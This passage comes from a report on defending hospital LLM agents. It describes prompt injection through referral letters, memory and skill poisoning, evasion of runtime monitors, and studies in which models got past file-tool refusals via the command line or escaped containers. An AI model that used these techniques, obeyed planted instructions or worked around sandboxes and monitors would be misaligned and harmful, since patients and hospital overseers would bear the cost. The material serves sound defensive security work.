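This could mislead a hospital. For example, suppose it adds referral letters to the prompt injection tree as a sixth way in, as easy as infecting a computer, and then hardens the original five. Three of the six routes now have high complexity and three have low, so the scores for the execution step and the path both drop to 2.22. But an attack using a referral letter is as easy as before, so its path should still score 3.89.

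This problem doesn't affect the path scores in the published comparison, because wherever the majority rule lowered an execution score, the preconditions score was already lower. A hospital that applies the method to its own systems could drop the rule and score each entry route separately.

### Long paths and linked steps

Taking the minimum doesn't account for a path's length, so a path with one step at 2.84 scores the same as a path with ten such steps. In practice, each extra step is another chance for the attacker to fail or be noticed. If every step had an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker would complete a one-step path half the time and a five-step path about 3% of the time.

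The researchers prefer the minimum because it identifies the bottleneck. Once one stage is hard enough, further spending on the other doesn't lower the score, so an organisation can see when it would be paying twice for the same protection. Multiplying the CVSS scores along a path instead would produce a number with no clear meaning, because the scores are not probabilities.

The minimum rule can also score a path too low when an early step removes the obstacles to a later one. FIRST's guidance on such chains gives an example with two flaws. One lets a remote attacker run code on a computer if a user there cooperates. The other gives full control of the computer to anyone who already has an ordinary account on it. FIRST combines the exploitability of the remote flaw with the impact of the local one, because an attacker who has used the remote flaw already has the access that the local flaw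 requires. The chain scores 8.8. Under the minimum rule, it would score 7.8, because the need for local access would still count as an obstacle.

An intruder who hijacks an agent with system-level access can run commands on its host. Flaws on that host that require local access may look hard to exploit when an analyst scores them separately, but the intruder already has that access. An assessment of lateral movement should therefore score each step based on the access the intruder has after the previous one.

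### What the scores can support

FIRST warns that CVSS measures the severity of a flaw and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk. A hospital can't use the scores to work out how likely an attack is, or whether its agent is safer than another hospital's. It can use them to compare defences on the same attack tree if it keeps the assumptions constant and looks at the change in the score more than the score itself.

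Much of the benefit comes from drawing the tree. To fill it in, security staff, software engineers and machine-learning specialists have to agree on every route an attacker could take and on what each defence would change. The researchers note that these groups often lack a common language. The finding that protecting users' computers does not stop attacks that use stolen logins follows from the list of routes, and would hold under any reasonable scoring system.

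Alerts, logs and audits don't change the exploitability score, because they don't make it harder for an attack to succeed. The researchers treat them as complementary measures that shorten an intruder's stay and limit the loss. In the attack on Ireland's health service, a working alert system could have stopped the intruders early without changing any path's score.

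## Detecting and removing a compromised agent while care continues

The intruders in Ireland's health service used tools that antivirus software recognised. An intruder who works through an agent may not need such tools, because staff expect the agent to sign in to other systems and run commands. Once staff suspect the agent, they have to remove it without cutting doctors and nurses off from the systems their patients depend on.

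### Why a hijacked agent looks normal

Security software mostly looks for known malicious programs and for behaviour that is unusual for an account or machine. A hijacked agent may involve neither. Brinsa points out that nobody hacked or forged anything in the Ontario note-taker case.

An agent's normal behaviour also varies more than an interface engine's. The engine sends the same kinds of message to the same systems every day, so a new destination stands out. An agent may open forty records for a ward list on Monday, search the imaging archive on Tuesday and run a scheduled check at night. A rule strict enough to catch an intruder's searches will probably also flag some of this work.

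Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *AGATE* that agents can do harm through sequences of ordinary operations. For example, an intruder could steal patient data by looking up a patient, saving a file and sending a message, each of which is routine.

Logs often don't record what prompted an agent to act. An EHR's audit log can show that the agent's account opened a record at 2.14 a.m., but not that the agent was following an instruction in a referral letter. If the agent uses a doctor's delegated login, the log may show only the doctor's name.

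The agent's own transcript contains more, but it sits on a host that the intruder may control. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), which reviewed the source code as of March 2026, found that OpenClaw's logs were ordinary files that could be altered after the agent wrote them. An intruder with system-level access could delete the incriminating lines.

### What an audit trail has to record

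To trace a wrong dose back to a planted instruction, investigators need records of four events:

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a document | The source, the time and an exact copy of the version it read |
| The model chooses an action | The full text sent to the model, including memory and skills, plus the model's version and its reply |
| The agent calls a tool | The action, its arguments, the source of each argument, the account used and any human approval |
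| A clinical system changes | The record, the old and new values, and an identifier for the tool call that made the change |

The same identifier has to appear in all four records. The EHR is the record most likely to lack it, because the EHR would have to store an identifier that another program supplies. Without a shared identifier, investigators have to match events by account and time, which fails if the agent and a doctor used the same login in the same minute.

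Recording the source of each tool-call argument is particularly useful. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records the user's prompt, the sequence of tool calls and the origin of each value in them, and joins these into a graph. If an agent emailed a scan to an outside address, the graph might show that the patient's number came from a clerk's request and the address came from a letter. Without working out what the model was thinking, an investigator could see that an outsider had chosen the destination.

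No log fully records why a model chose an action. If investigators ask the model for its reasons, the explanation it generates may omit the sentence that influenced the action. But if they have the exact input, they can remove a suspicious sentence, rerun the model several times and see whether its behaviour changes.

Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using fixed rules, rather than a model, to allow or deny each action, and by storing the grounds for each decision. They ran 63 test scenarios a total of 252 times, and replaying the stored evidence reproduced the live record for every scenario on both platforms. But they also found that rewriting parameters could bypass the checks.

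A complete audit trail is itself a risk because it holds a second copy of everything the agent has read about patients. The hospital should keep it on a separate machine, restrict access to it as strictly as access to the EHR, and let the agent add entries but not change them.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Researchers have tested monitors that detect hijacked agents, but on test suites rather than in hospitals. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a monitor that gives the agent decoys, such as fake tools that no legitimate task requires. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor detected 117 of 129 successful attacks (90.7%) and raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs. The decoys can't catch an attack that uses only the agent's real tools in a normal-looking way, and the researchers had not yet measured false alarms with other models.

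Another approach uses a monitor to check each tool call against formal rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied this approach to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. The monitor detected 69% to 80% of attacks but also flagged 26% to 44% of harmless runs, depending on how the researchers classified the tools.

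False alarms matter so much because hijacked tasks are rare. If a share *h* of tasks are hijacked, and a monitor detects a share *d* of those and fires on a share *f* of the others, then the share of its alarms that are real is

*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Suppose a hospital's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day and one of them is hijacked. A monitor with 75% detection and a 30% false-alarm rate would raise about 300 false alarms a day, more than a small security team could investigate, and only one alarm in 400 would be real. AgentShield's result of zero false alarms in 485 is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.79%. At that rate there would be about eight false alarms a day, which a small team could investigate, and one alarm in ten would be real.

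A monitor that blocks actions can also interrupt legitimate work. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios included at least one denial. On a ward, a denial might delay a result.

Attackers can also target the monitor. Some of the rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* depended on whether a value had appeared in an earlier tool result. Planted text also reaches the agent through tool results, so an attacker could supply the required evidence. Doing so reversed the monitor's verdict 99% of the time. Accepting evidence only from trusted sources, such as an account directory, stopped the tested evasion without changing the detection or false-alarm rates.

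Detection is easier when an agent has a narrow job. A radiology summariser never needs to contact the pharmacy, so a hospital can set an alarm for any attempt to do so. The hospital can also plant a fictitious patient record or an unused password and watch for anyone who opens the record or tries the password.

### Removing the agent

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that responders first take away what the agent can do, before they know where the malicious text is. Replacing the model does not end the incident, because the instructions may be in a memory file or a skill. For an edge-side agent in a hospital, the work would go roughly as follows:

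1. **Stop the agent.** Staff shut down the agent's main process, turn off its automatic restart and isolate the host from the network. Closing the chat window is not enough, and a program that the agent started can keep running without it. If time allows, investigators copy the host's disk and working memory before anyone switches it off.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** These include refresh tokens, service-account passwords, the connectors' credentials and any staff passwords saved on the host. According to *ASTELD* (2026), OpenClaw keeps keys and tokens unencrypted in its configuration files, so the hospital should assume that the intruder copied all of them. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so an access token may keep working for up to an hour or so after revocation.
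3. **Check every system it wrote to.** The search has to start from the earliest possible time of the compromise, which may be weeks before anyone noticed. It should cover orders, notes, messages to staff, requests to other agents and anything that the interface engine passed on.
4. **Inspect what the agent will load next time.** This means its memory, identity and instruction files, scheduled tasks, skills and plugins. Investigators compare them with approved copies.
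5. **Rebuild the host.** An intruder with system-level access could have changed anything on it, so staff reinstall the operating system and the agent from trusted copies. They should not restore the agent's old folder from a backup, which may contain the same planted instructions.

The hospital can then return the agent's access in stages, starting with test data and ending with network and messaging access. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also advises keeping backups where agents' accounts cannot reach them, with at least one copy offline or under separate administration, because an attacker may try to destroy the backups.

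### How memory and scheduled tasks restart a compromise

Suppose an attacker's letter makes an agent save a note saying that an outside clinic should receive copies of discharge letters. Staff notice an odd email, restart the agent and see nothing wrong. The next time someone asks it to send a discharge letter, it reads the note and adds the clinic's address.

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of persistence on a live OpenClaw installation connected to real email, payment and file systems, though not in a hospital. They planted false material in one session and made an ordinary-looking request in another. With nothing planted, four leading models carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation 24.6% of the time on average. The rate rose to 64.3% with altered identity files, 68.3% with malicious skills and 74.4% with false memories.

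Staff can miss a poisoned memory in a quick inspection. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how an entry lies dormant until a user makes a request similar to the one it targets, such as sending an email. Staff could also miss it if they test the agent only in the ward's shared channel. In the OpenClaw version that Shapira and colleagues used, the long-term memory file loaded in private sessions but not in group chats.

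Telling a compromised agent to stop doesn't remove a malicious entry from its storage. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes an attack in which a user corrects the agent, but the agent relapses when it next retrieves the entry. Marking an entry as invalid may fail too. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a withdrawn policy and its replacement. None of the systems enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two returned both policies with the withdrawn one ranked higher, and agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The researchers' remedy is a separate program that checks whether each entry is still valid before the agent sees it.

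A scheduled task that fetches instructions from an outside web page every half hour can restore a deleted memory, and a remaining memory can lead the agent to recreate a deleted task. Staff therefore have to clean the memory, tasks and skills together while the agent is off. On older OpenClaw installations, they should also check the "heartbeat" file, which the agent loaded on every turn, not only during background checks.

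Protecting an agent's memory and identity files in advance can also block legitimate updates. When Wang, Tu and colleagues told agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing these files, the success rate for planting false material fell from 87% to 5%, but the rate at which agents saved legitimate updates fell from 100% to about 6%.

Selectively cleaning an agent's memory is still experimental. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories and notes that they are often entangled with useful ones. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026), a review of research on agent security, found little work on recovery after a compromise. For now, a hospital would do better to discard the whole memory and start again from a reviewed copy. The hospital loses little if the agent has kept all clinical facts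 in the EHR and only working preferences in its own files.

### Repairing altered clinical data

An error that a compromised agent introduces into a patient's record can keep causing harm after the hospital removes the agent. If the agent deletes a penicillin allergy, for example, the change may reach the pharmacy system, a discharge letter may omit the allergy, and a doctor may prescribe penicillin as a result. Restoring the allergy in the original record doesn't correct the letter or reverse a dose the patient has already received.

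Restoring the whole database from a backup would erase staff's legitimate entries since that backup along with the agent's. Unless the EHR can reverse only one account's changes, clinicians have to check the agent's entries one by one against laboratory reports, scans and what patients remember. If the agent shared a doctor's login, they may first have to work out whether the agent or the doctor wrote each entry.

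Hospitals seem poorly prepared for this. In *Your imaging may be stone-cold normal, but if they look sick*, Thompson, Khalid and colleagues interviewed 12 US clinicians and surveyed 303 in the US, the UK and Canada. Clinicians thought altered data could be catastrophic, but no participant mentioned security controls or training to deal with it. They trusted their own judgement to catch values that didn't fit the patient. This may work for a wildly wrong potassium result, but a doctor has little reason to suspect a plausible change, such as a missing allergy.

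### Evidence that downtime harms patients

Disconnecting everything would often be the safest way to protect the computers from an intruder, but it also cuts staff off from records, results and orders. Ransomware does much the same, so studies of ransomware give some idea of how much disconnection would disrupt care.

The best evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). An earlier version, by McGlave and colleagues, used claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to study 74 attacks that affected 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had gone home or died in the five weeks before it. They made the same comparison at hospitals without an attack to account for longer-stay patients tending to be sicker.

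Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raised the risk of dying in hospital by 1.27 percentage points from an average of 3.74%, a relative increase of 34%. A comparison with hospitals attacked later gives 1.40 points, or 38%. The first estimate has a standard error of 0.44 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. This amounts to about four additional deaths, plausibly one to six, for every 300 such patients in hospital when an attack begins.

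Excluding the two largest attacks makes the result less certain, lowering the first estimate to 1.15 points with a standard error of 0.60. The earlier version also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so part of the effect may be a change in when or where patients died.

Attacks also affect nearby hospitals, although the evidence is mixed. Neprash and colleagues found no detectable rise in deaths among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. At facilities near an attacked hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The study covered one attack and few such patients, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The findings are compatible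 because a crowded emergency department endangers new arrivals more than patients already on a ward.

Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies and searched Reddit for accounts by patients and staff. They catalogued 316 harms, 132 from the studies and 184 from Reddit. These counts don't measure how common each harm is, but the harms themselves show which patients are at risk. Patients with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries can't wait for a delayed scan or blood test. Patients with cancer or diabetes may depend on digital systems for treatment and deteriorate quickly without them.

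A failure can spread widely without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the nearly 1,100 internet-based services they examined, 239 supported direct patient care. They did not measure patients' outcomes, but the outage shows how much clinical work a single security product can interrupt.

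### What fallback procedures require

Hospitals often practise for short outages, but *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful attack at more than 24 days. Blank paper forms may be enough for a ward for one night, but keeping paper records for three weeks requires extra staff, storage and a plan for entering everything into the EHR afterwards.

The failures that Straw and colleagues collected suggest what a hospital needs to have ready:

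- Recent offline copies of patients' medication lists, allergies and treatment plans. In some attacks, cancer specialists had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory.
- Printed emergency protocols, since staff lost the ones on the internal website.
- Telephones or radios that don't depend on the hospital network, and a way to open electronic doors.
- A second person to check doses and specimen labels by hand. Laboratory staff reported more wrong names and case numbers on specimens.
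- Agreements with other hospitals to take patients who can't wait.

Sending patients elsewhere is hardest for rural hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite research that found the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times further from attacked rural hospitals than from attacked urban ones. Thompson and colleagues add that paper charts and personal phones also introduce risks, so staff need to practise with them before they have to rely on them.

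### A suspected agent at 3 a.m.

Consider a hypothetical hospital where an agent drafts medication orders and doctors sign them. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend human approval of this kind before an LLM's changes reach a patient's record. At 3 a.m. a pharmacist notices two orders for a blood thinner at double the usual dose, with nothing in the notes to explain it. The agent has drafted 60 orders since midnight. Doctors have signed 25 of them, and nurses have already given the drugs for ten. The duty manager has three options:

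| Response | What it stops | What the wards lose | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the EHR and interface engine | All changes and theft through these systems | Records, orders and results for every patient | Drugs already given, and any intruder on other machines |
| Make the agent's access read-only | New drafts and changes | Only the drafting | The intruder can still read records and send them out |
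| Revoke the agent's tokens and isolate its host | Most activity through the agent | All of the agent's work | Copied credentials of other accounts, and access tokens that have not expired |

Revoking the tokens and isolating the host is the best first step here. Doctors can write orders themselves for the rest of the night, whereas full disconnection would put every patient at some risk to stop one agent. Read-only access would suit a drafting fault with no sign of an intruder, but here it could leave an intruder connected. The manager also needs to get the agent's process stopped, or its next scheduled check, at half past three, may restart it.

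A hospital can remove a compromised agent without disrupting care only if it can revoke the agent's tokens separately from staff logins. If the agent acts under the on-call doctor's login and the hospital can stop it only by disabling that account, the doctor loses access while on call.

Revoking the agent's access doesn't undo the 60 orders. The pharmacist puts the 35 unsigned drafts and the 15 signed but unfilled orders on hold, while a doctor examines the ten patients who have received drugs. Some of the held orders may be for urgent antibiotics, so another doctor reviews them all and rewrites the urgent antibiotic orders by hand.

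Sign-ins from the agent's host to other servers, or activity on its accounts from another address after revocation, would suggest that the intruder no longer needs the agent. The hospital could then close its outside connections and cut off the affected part of the network, and disconnect the EHR only if the intruder appears to have reached it. A doctor should take part in that decision, because the wards need time to print medication lists before they lose access to the EHR.

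## Limiting what a compromised agent can reach

By the time a hospital isolates an agent it suspects is compromised, an intruder may have had hours to use the agent's accounts and host. How far the intruder gets depends on controls the hospital set up beforehand. These controls are meant to block the intruder's next steps once an attack on the agent has worked, perhaps through a referral letter with planted instructions.

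Some safeguards are instructions to the model about what not to do. Others are built into the software and network around the model and block an action regardless of the model's output. The second kind is much more dependable because the attacker controls the model.

### Rules that depend on the model's obedience

With content labels, the program around the model marks text from outside, such as a letter or a web page, as untrusted, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to follow any instructions in that text. This can stop an attack before the model requests a harmful tool call, but the label has no further effect if the model follows the planted text anyway.

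Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes a framework for OpenClaw agents that attaches a record of the sender's identity, the channel and the time to each incoming message, and labels display names, quoted messages and tool results as untrusted. The agent also has written rules, including one to ask the user when an instruction is ambiguous. Maiti reports that the labels made agents less likely to follow injected instructions in testing, but gives no figures and calls this the most brittle layer of the design.

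*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why rules in the prompt are brittle, using a test that James Anderson set out in 1972 for access-control mechanisms. Every access must pass through the mechanism, the program under control must be unable to change it, and it must be simple enough to verify. A rule in the prompt meets none of these requirements, because the model may not apply it, injected text in the same input can override it, and nobody can check in advance whether the model will follow the rule or the injected text.

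Software that restricts an agent from outside the model can also fail if it covers only one route to a file or host. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents in containers, not in a hospital. The file tool in Google's Gemini CLI refused to write outside the agent's working folder. In all five runs with a real model, the model used the command line to write the file outside that folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The web-fetching tools of Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code checked which host they were contacting, but a command could reach an internal host without any check. An agent with system-level access has a command line, so a hospital has to apply its limits to everything the agent runs.

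A single design can mix both kinds of control. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* (Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues, 2026) proposes six agents, not yet built, for heart and lung surgery patients. Software outside the model gives each agent a fixed list of tools and requires a clinician's digital signature before certain changes. The agents must also consult a clinician when the model rates its own confidence below 0.75. An ordinary program checks this score and treats a missing one as zero, but the model generates the score, so planted text that changes the model's recommendation could also raise its stated confidence.

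### Sandboxing

A sandbox stops an attacker who has hijacked an agent from moving on to its host computer. The agent's commands run in an environment that contains only chosen folders, so it can't read a technician's saved password or install a program that starts with the computer. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Stronger sandboxes, such as Google's gVisor, intercept a program's requests with a substitute kernel that sits between the program and the host's kernel.

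*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox works only if all the relevant effects pass through it. Running an agent's commands in a sandbox protects the workstation, but it doesn't protect patient records that the agent can change through a connector outside the sandbox.

Sandboxes also have flaws. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (Alzahrani and Alaskar, 2026) cites research that found that leading models could escape containers by exploiting misconfigurations and some weaknesses in the underlying software.

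*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito et al., 2026) describes a sandboxed agent system that has operated at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan since 14 September 2026. The model, Kimi K2.6, runs on a single server inside the hospital's closed network. The agent can write and run programs, but its sandbox can reach the internet and the hospital network only through interfaces the developers prepared. Each user has a separate workspace.

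Enda and colleagues accept that an attachment could still carry planted instructions, but argue that the damage would stay within the user's own conversation and workspace, plus any shared folders the user may write to. Staff can save successful procedures in those shared folders as "recipes" for colleagues to rerun, so a poisoned recipe could carry an attack from one user to the next.

The evaluation measured answer quality and whether the agent used the expected tools, but it did not include attacks on the sandbox. The agent has no connection to the EHR yet, so staff give it exported files. The developers plan to add that connection, and once they do, the sandbox alone will no longer determine what a hijacked agent can reach.

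### Credential proxies

A credential proxy is a separate program that holds the agent's credentials. The agent sends each request without credentials, and the proxy checks the request against its rules, adds the credentials, forwards the request and returns the response. An intruder who controls the agent can't copy the credentials and use them from another computer, and the hospital has fewer credentials to change after a break-in.

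Agents often hold their keys directly. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many frameworks guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. In tests by Li and colleagues, a process could read the environment variables of any other process under the same user account. When the researchers asked for a secret stored this way, OpenAI's Codex CLI printed it in all five runs and Claude Code printed it in four of five. Gemini CLI masked it every time. A proxy therefore has to run at least under a different account from the agent, and preferably on a different machine.

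Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a proxy sold by their employer, Corvic. They ran 16 checks, such as searching the agent's environment for keys and seeing whether the proxy sent a key to the wrong website. The proxy passed them all, and a signed-in request to GitHub still worked. The vendor's checks only test that the product functions, which is roughly how the researchers describe them. One connection exposed no key but didn't work, because its configuration put the key in the wrong part of the request.

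The same researchers used their own judgement to score several threats from 1 to 25, before and after adding the proxy. The score for theft of keys from the agent's environment fell from 20 to 4, while indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12 and connections with too much access from 20 to 15. The exact numbers mean little, but the order is plausible, because an intruder who never sees the EHR key can still use the agent to request a thousand records through the proxy.

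A proxy could limit what a compromised agent can reach by offering specific actions instead of general access. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that lets an agent make narrowly defined requests it can't export, and a plan for evaluating the prototype. A hospital version might let the agent fetch one named patient's potassium results but block a search of the whole ward.

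### Egress control and segmentation

Many intrusions need to send data out and fetch further instructions or malware. Egress control blocks both, usually by allowing connections only to a list of permitted destinations and blocking and logging everything else.

A compromised agent can still send stolen data to a permitted destination. In Maiti's design, research and development agents may contact GitHub, and operations agents may contact Slack and Telegram. Attackers can open accounts on all of these services. A rule that permits GitHub by its address permits an attacker's repository as well as the company's, so the hospital would need a proxy that also checks which account or repository the agent is using. Lists of permitted sites also need updating because large services often change their network addresses.

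Egress control applies at the edge of the network, so it does little to stop lateral movement inside it. Segmentation limits that movement. A hospital can put the agent's host in its own zone and open only the connections its task requires. A radiology summariser might reach the imaging archive and the EHR's FHIR service, but no other workstation and no domain controller. An intruder on that host would then lose most of the routes that made Ireland's flat network easy to cross.

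The connections that segmentation leaves open lead to patient data. If the agent's zone has a connection to the interface engine, segmentation won't stop an intruder from misusing it, because firewall rules between zones usually control which machines can communicate and don't check which patients a request concerns.

### Narrow, pre-approved tools

A fixed list of tools lets the hospital choose in advance what the agent can do. The ward manager's agent could have one tool that lists today's patients and another that fetches a potassium result. If the model requests anything else, the program around it rejects the request. This blocks the improvised steps that make a hijacked agent dangerous, such as searching the host for passwords.

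The list of tools has to replace the command line, because leaving both in place recreates the problem that Li and colleagues found with the file tool. The list also has to restrict what each tool accepts. A tool that accepts any message and any address can send any record to anyone. A safer version would accept only addresses from the hospital's directory of clinics.

Splitting work among several agents doesn't automatically narrow their access. In all 45 runs where Li and colleagues checked, a helper agent could write outside the working folder if and only if its parent could. A hospital that wants a helper to have fewer permissions than its parent must set those limits itself.

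Even when an agent's tools are fixed, the model still decides which ones to use and in what order. An intruder can combine a permitted search with a permitted message, so somebody has to review combinations of tools as well as the individual tools.

### Human approval

Requiring human approval pauses an action just before it takes effect. This control is partly outside the model because software can enforce the pause until someone agrees, but a tired clerk may approve any request.

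People outside hospitals already approve permission prompts without reading them carefully. In a study of 16 users, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three read the prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files.

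Requesting approval less often helps only if the system still asks about the right actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvers who grow less careful with each prompt. When the system asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and actions it no longer asked about accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The paper acknowledges that this result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue.

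*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to complete a task when someone denies a request. If a doctor refuses to let an agent email a scan, the agent might post it in a chat channel instead, unless software prevents this.

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Code asked for approval 84% less often when it could run commands freely in a sandbox. The paper adds that this is safe only if the sandbox is correctly configured. A hospital could let an agent draft and calculate freely inside a sandbox and require approval only when something leaves it. The program around the model should write the approval prompt, because a hijacked model could describe the action misleadingly.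 The prompt should state the recipient, the patient and the number of records.

### Contained agents that trust one another

Of the health-related studies discussed here, only Alzahrani and Alaskar's tested its own containment by attacking it. They built Connexin, a system for clinical research in which each agent runs in its own container on its own network. Agents can communicate only through a relay, which checks whether each message follows a permitted route and writes it to an audit log. The system had passed all of its own tests.

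The researchers then replaced one agent with a script that behaved like an intruder and ran each attack 100 times. The relay blocked all 500 attempts to go around it or use a forbidden route. The other 600 attempts all succeeded. The script could send messages in another agent's name, resend old ones, read another agent's mail, mark that mail as handled, read the audit log and connect to the internet.

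The relay accepted whatever sender name a message carried without verifying it. It therefore logged the forged messages under the innocent agent's name, and investigators who relied on the log would have blamed that agent. The relay also kept no record of who had read another agent's messages.

A revised relay gave each agent its own token, let only the owner read a mailbox, closed the audit log to agents and removed the route to the internet. It blocked all 1,200 attempts, including a new attack that used no token. The change took about 80 lines of code and added roughly a quarter of a millisecond to each message.

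A script repeated the same requests, so the 600 successes are better read as six weaknesses than as 600 separate findings. The test ran on one host with made-up data and no LLM. It did not cover sandbox escapes or attacks on the relay itself. Even with the revised relay, an intruder could hide patient data in messages that the agent is allowed to send.

### Nine caged agents at a healthcare company

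Maiti's *Caging the Agents* describes nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. The agents ran on Google's cloud, not in a hospital, and their work included software development, operations and security.

An audit on 11 March 2026 found 12 keys in one agent's shell start-up file, including a GitHub token and credentials for the company's AI model provider. On two machines, every account could read the file that held the agent's stored credentials. The audit rated four findings on three of the nine machines as high severity, and the company fixed them the same day. Some less serious findings, such as tokens scattered across settings files, were still open when Maiti wrote. The company had released a machine image with stricter file permissions on 16 February, but this evidently did not make every running machine safe.

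The proposed defence has four layers: a gVisor sandbox, a credential proxy, a list of permitted destinations for each agent, and the labels and rules in the prompt. Maiti reasons, soundly, that an intruder whose planted text gets past the labels still faces the other three controls, which don't depend on the model.

But the fleet had not yet reached that design. The abstract describes the architecture as deployed, but the paper later calls it the current migration target, which would run on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. The latest machine image, from 9 March, logged outgoing connections and filtered some website lookups, but had no gVisor sandbox, no credential proxy and no list of permitted destinations for each agent. All nine agents had the written rules, which belong to the layer Maiti considers weakest.

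Maiti reports 90 days of results, but the dated hardening stages span only 34 days, from 3 February to 9 March. The evidence from this period consists of configuration changes and audit findings, with no measurement of attacks before and after the hardening.

Maiti also claims direct protection against nine of the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos*, but matched each case to a layer without rerunning the attacks. One of the nine involves agents helping each other, which the paper's own table lists as needing no defence, so eight would be a fairer count. Some of the matches are also doubtful. For the disclosure of 124 email records, Maiti relies on egress control and content labels. But the agent gave the records to the person it was talking to, and a list of permitted destinations has to let an agent reply to people.

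An OpenClaw agent named Tony audited the fleet. Tony can log in to all nine machines, so an intruder who hijacks it needs only one more step to reach any of them. The planned design also allows audit agents to contact the cloud's metadata service, where a program can obtain credentials for the machine it runs on. The company limits Tony's cloud permissions and records Tony's actions in a log that the agent can't alter. These measures would help investigators, but they would not stop an intruder from logging in to the other machines through Tony.

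Maiti acknowledges this problem and suggests either using ordinary scanners or separating the program that finds faults from the one that fixes them. An ordinary scanner seems better for most of this work, because checking file permissions and searching for text that resembles a key don't require a language model, and text instructions can't make a fixed program do something else.

### An operating system for hospital agents

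Yang and colleagues borrow the idea of skills from OpenClaw but remove most of the freedom OpenClaw gives an agent. Each role, such as patient, clinician or triage, has an agent with its own restricted account on a Linux system. The agent can't open network connections, load new code or read files outside its assigned area. It works through skills the hospital has reviewed, and these skills use narrow connectors to reach systems such as the laboratory and pharmacy.

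The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if planted text takes over the model. An intruder would be unable to use the command line, add skills or connect directly to other machines. Separate accounts could also prevent the forged names that Alzahrani and Alaskar found, because the operating system can record which account wrote a file.

Agents communicate only by writing to shared clinical documents, which triggers a notification to other agents. For example, if a patient's agent detects an abnormal heart rate, it adds an alert to the record, and a clinician's agent reads the alert.

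This leaves a path for prompt injection. Patients' agents record what patients report about themselves in symptom logs, which clinicians' agents read. A patient, or someone using the patient's phone, could include instructions in a symptom report. The clinician's agent can write medication orders and follow-up plans, so the instructions would pass from an account with little authority to one with much more. File permissions wouldn't prevent this, because they control who may write a document but not whether its contents are safe for a model to read.

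The claim that the design has "no network stack to secure" also applies only to the agents. The connectors to the laboratory and pharmacy still need network access and probably credentials, so the skills that use them are the most valuable targets. Someone has to review each skill, and a reviewer's mistake would affect every agent with access to it.

The experiment only compared ways of finding documents in patient records and did not test any of these protections. The new method and the best alternative both found about 88% of the relevant documents, but 78% of what the new method retrieved was relevant, compared with 35% for the alternative. That could help a clinician, and retrieving fewer documents might slightly reduce exposure to planted text, but the results don't show whether an intruder could break out. The model ran on Alibaba's cloud, whereas agents barred from outside connections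 would need a local model or an exception to that rule.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is stronger for the retrieval method than for the safety enforcement. They also leave out data exchange with existing EHR systems, for which a hospital would have to make the first exceptions to the design's restrictions.

### An isolated radiology service

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a more modest system at University Hospital Bonn, a chat service that runs on one server in the hospital's data centre. Staff have used it in daily work, and it is now an official service for more than 10,000 employees, though the paper doesn't report how many use it.

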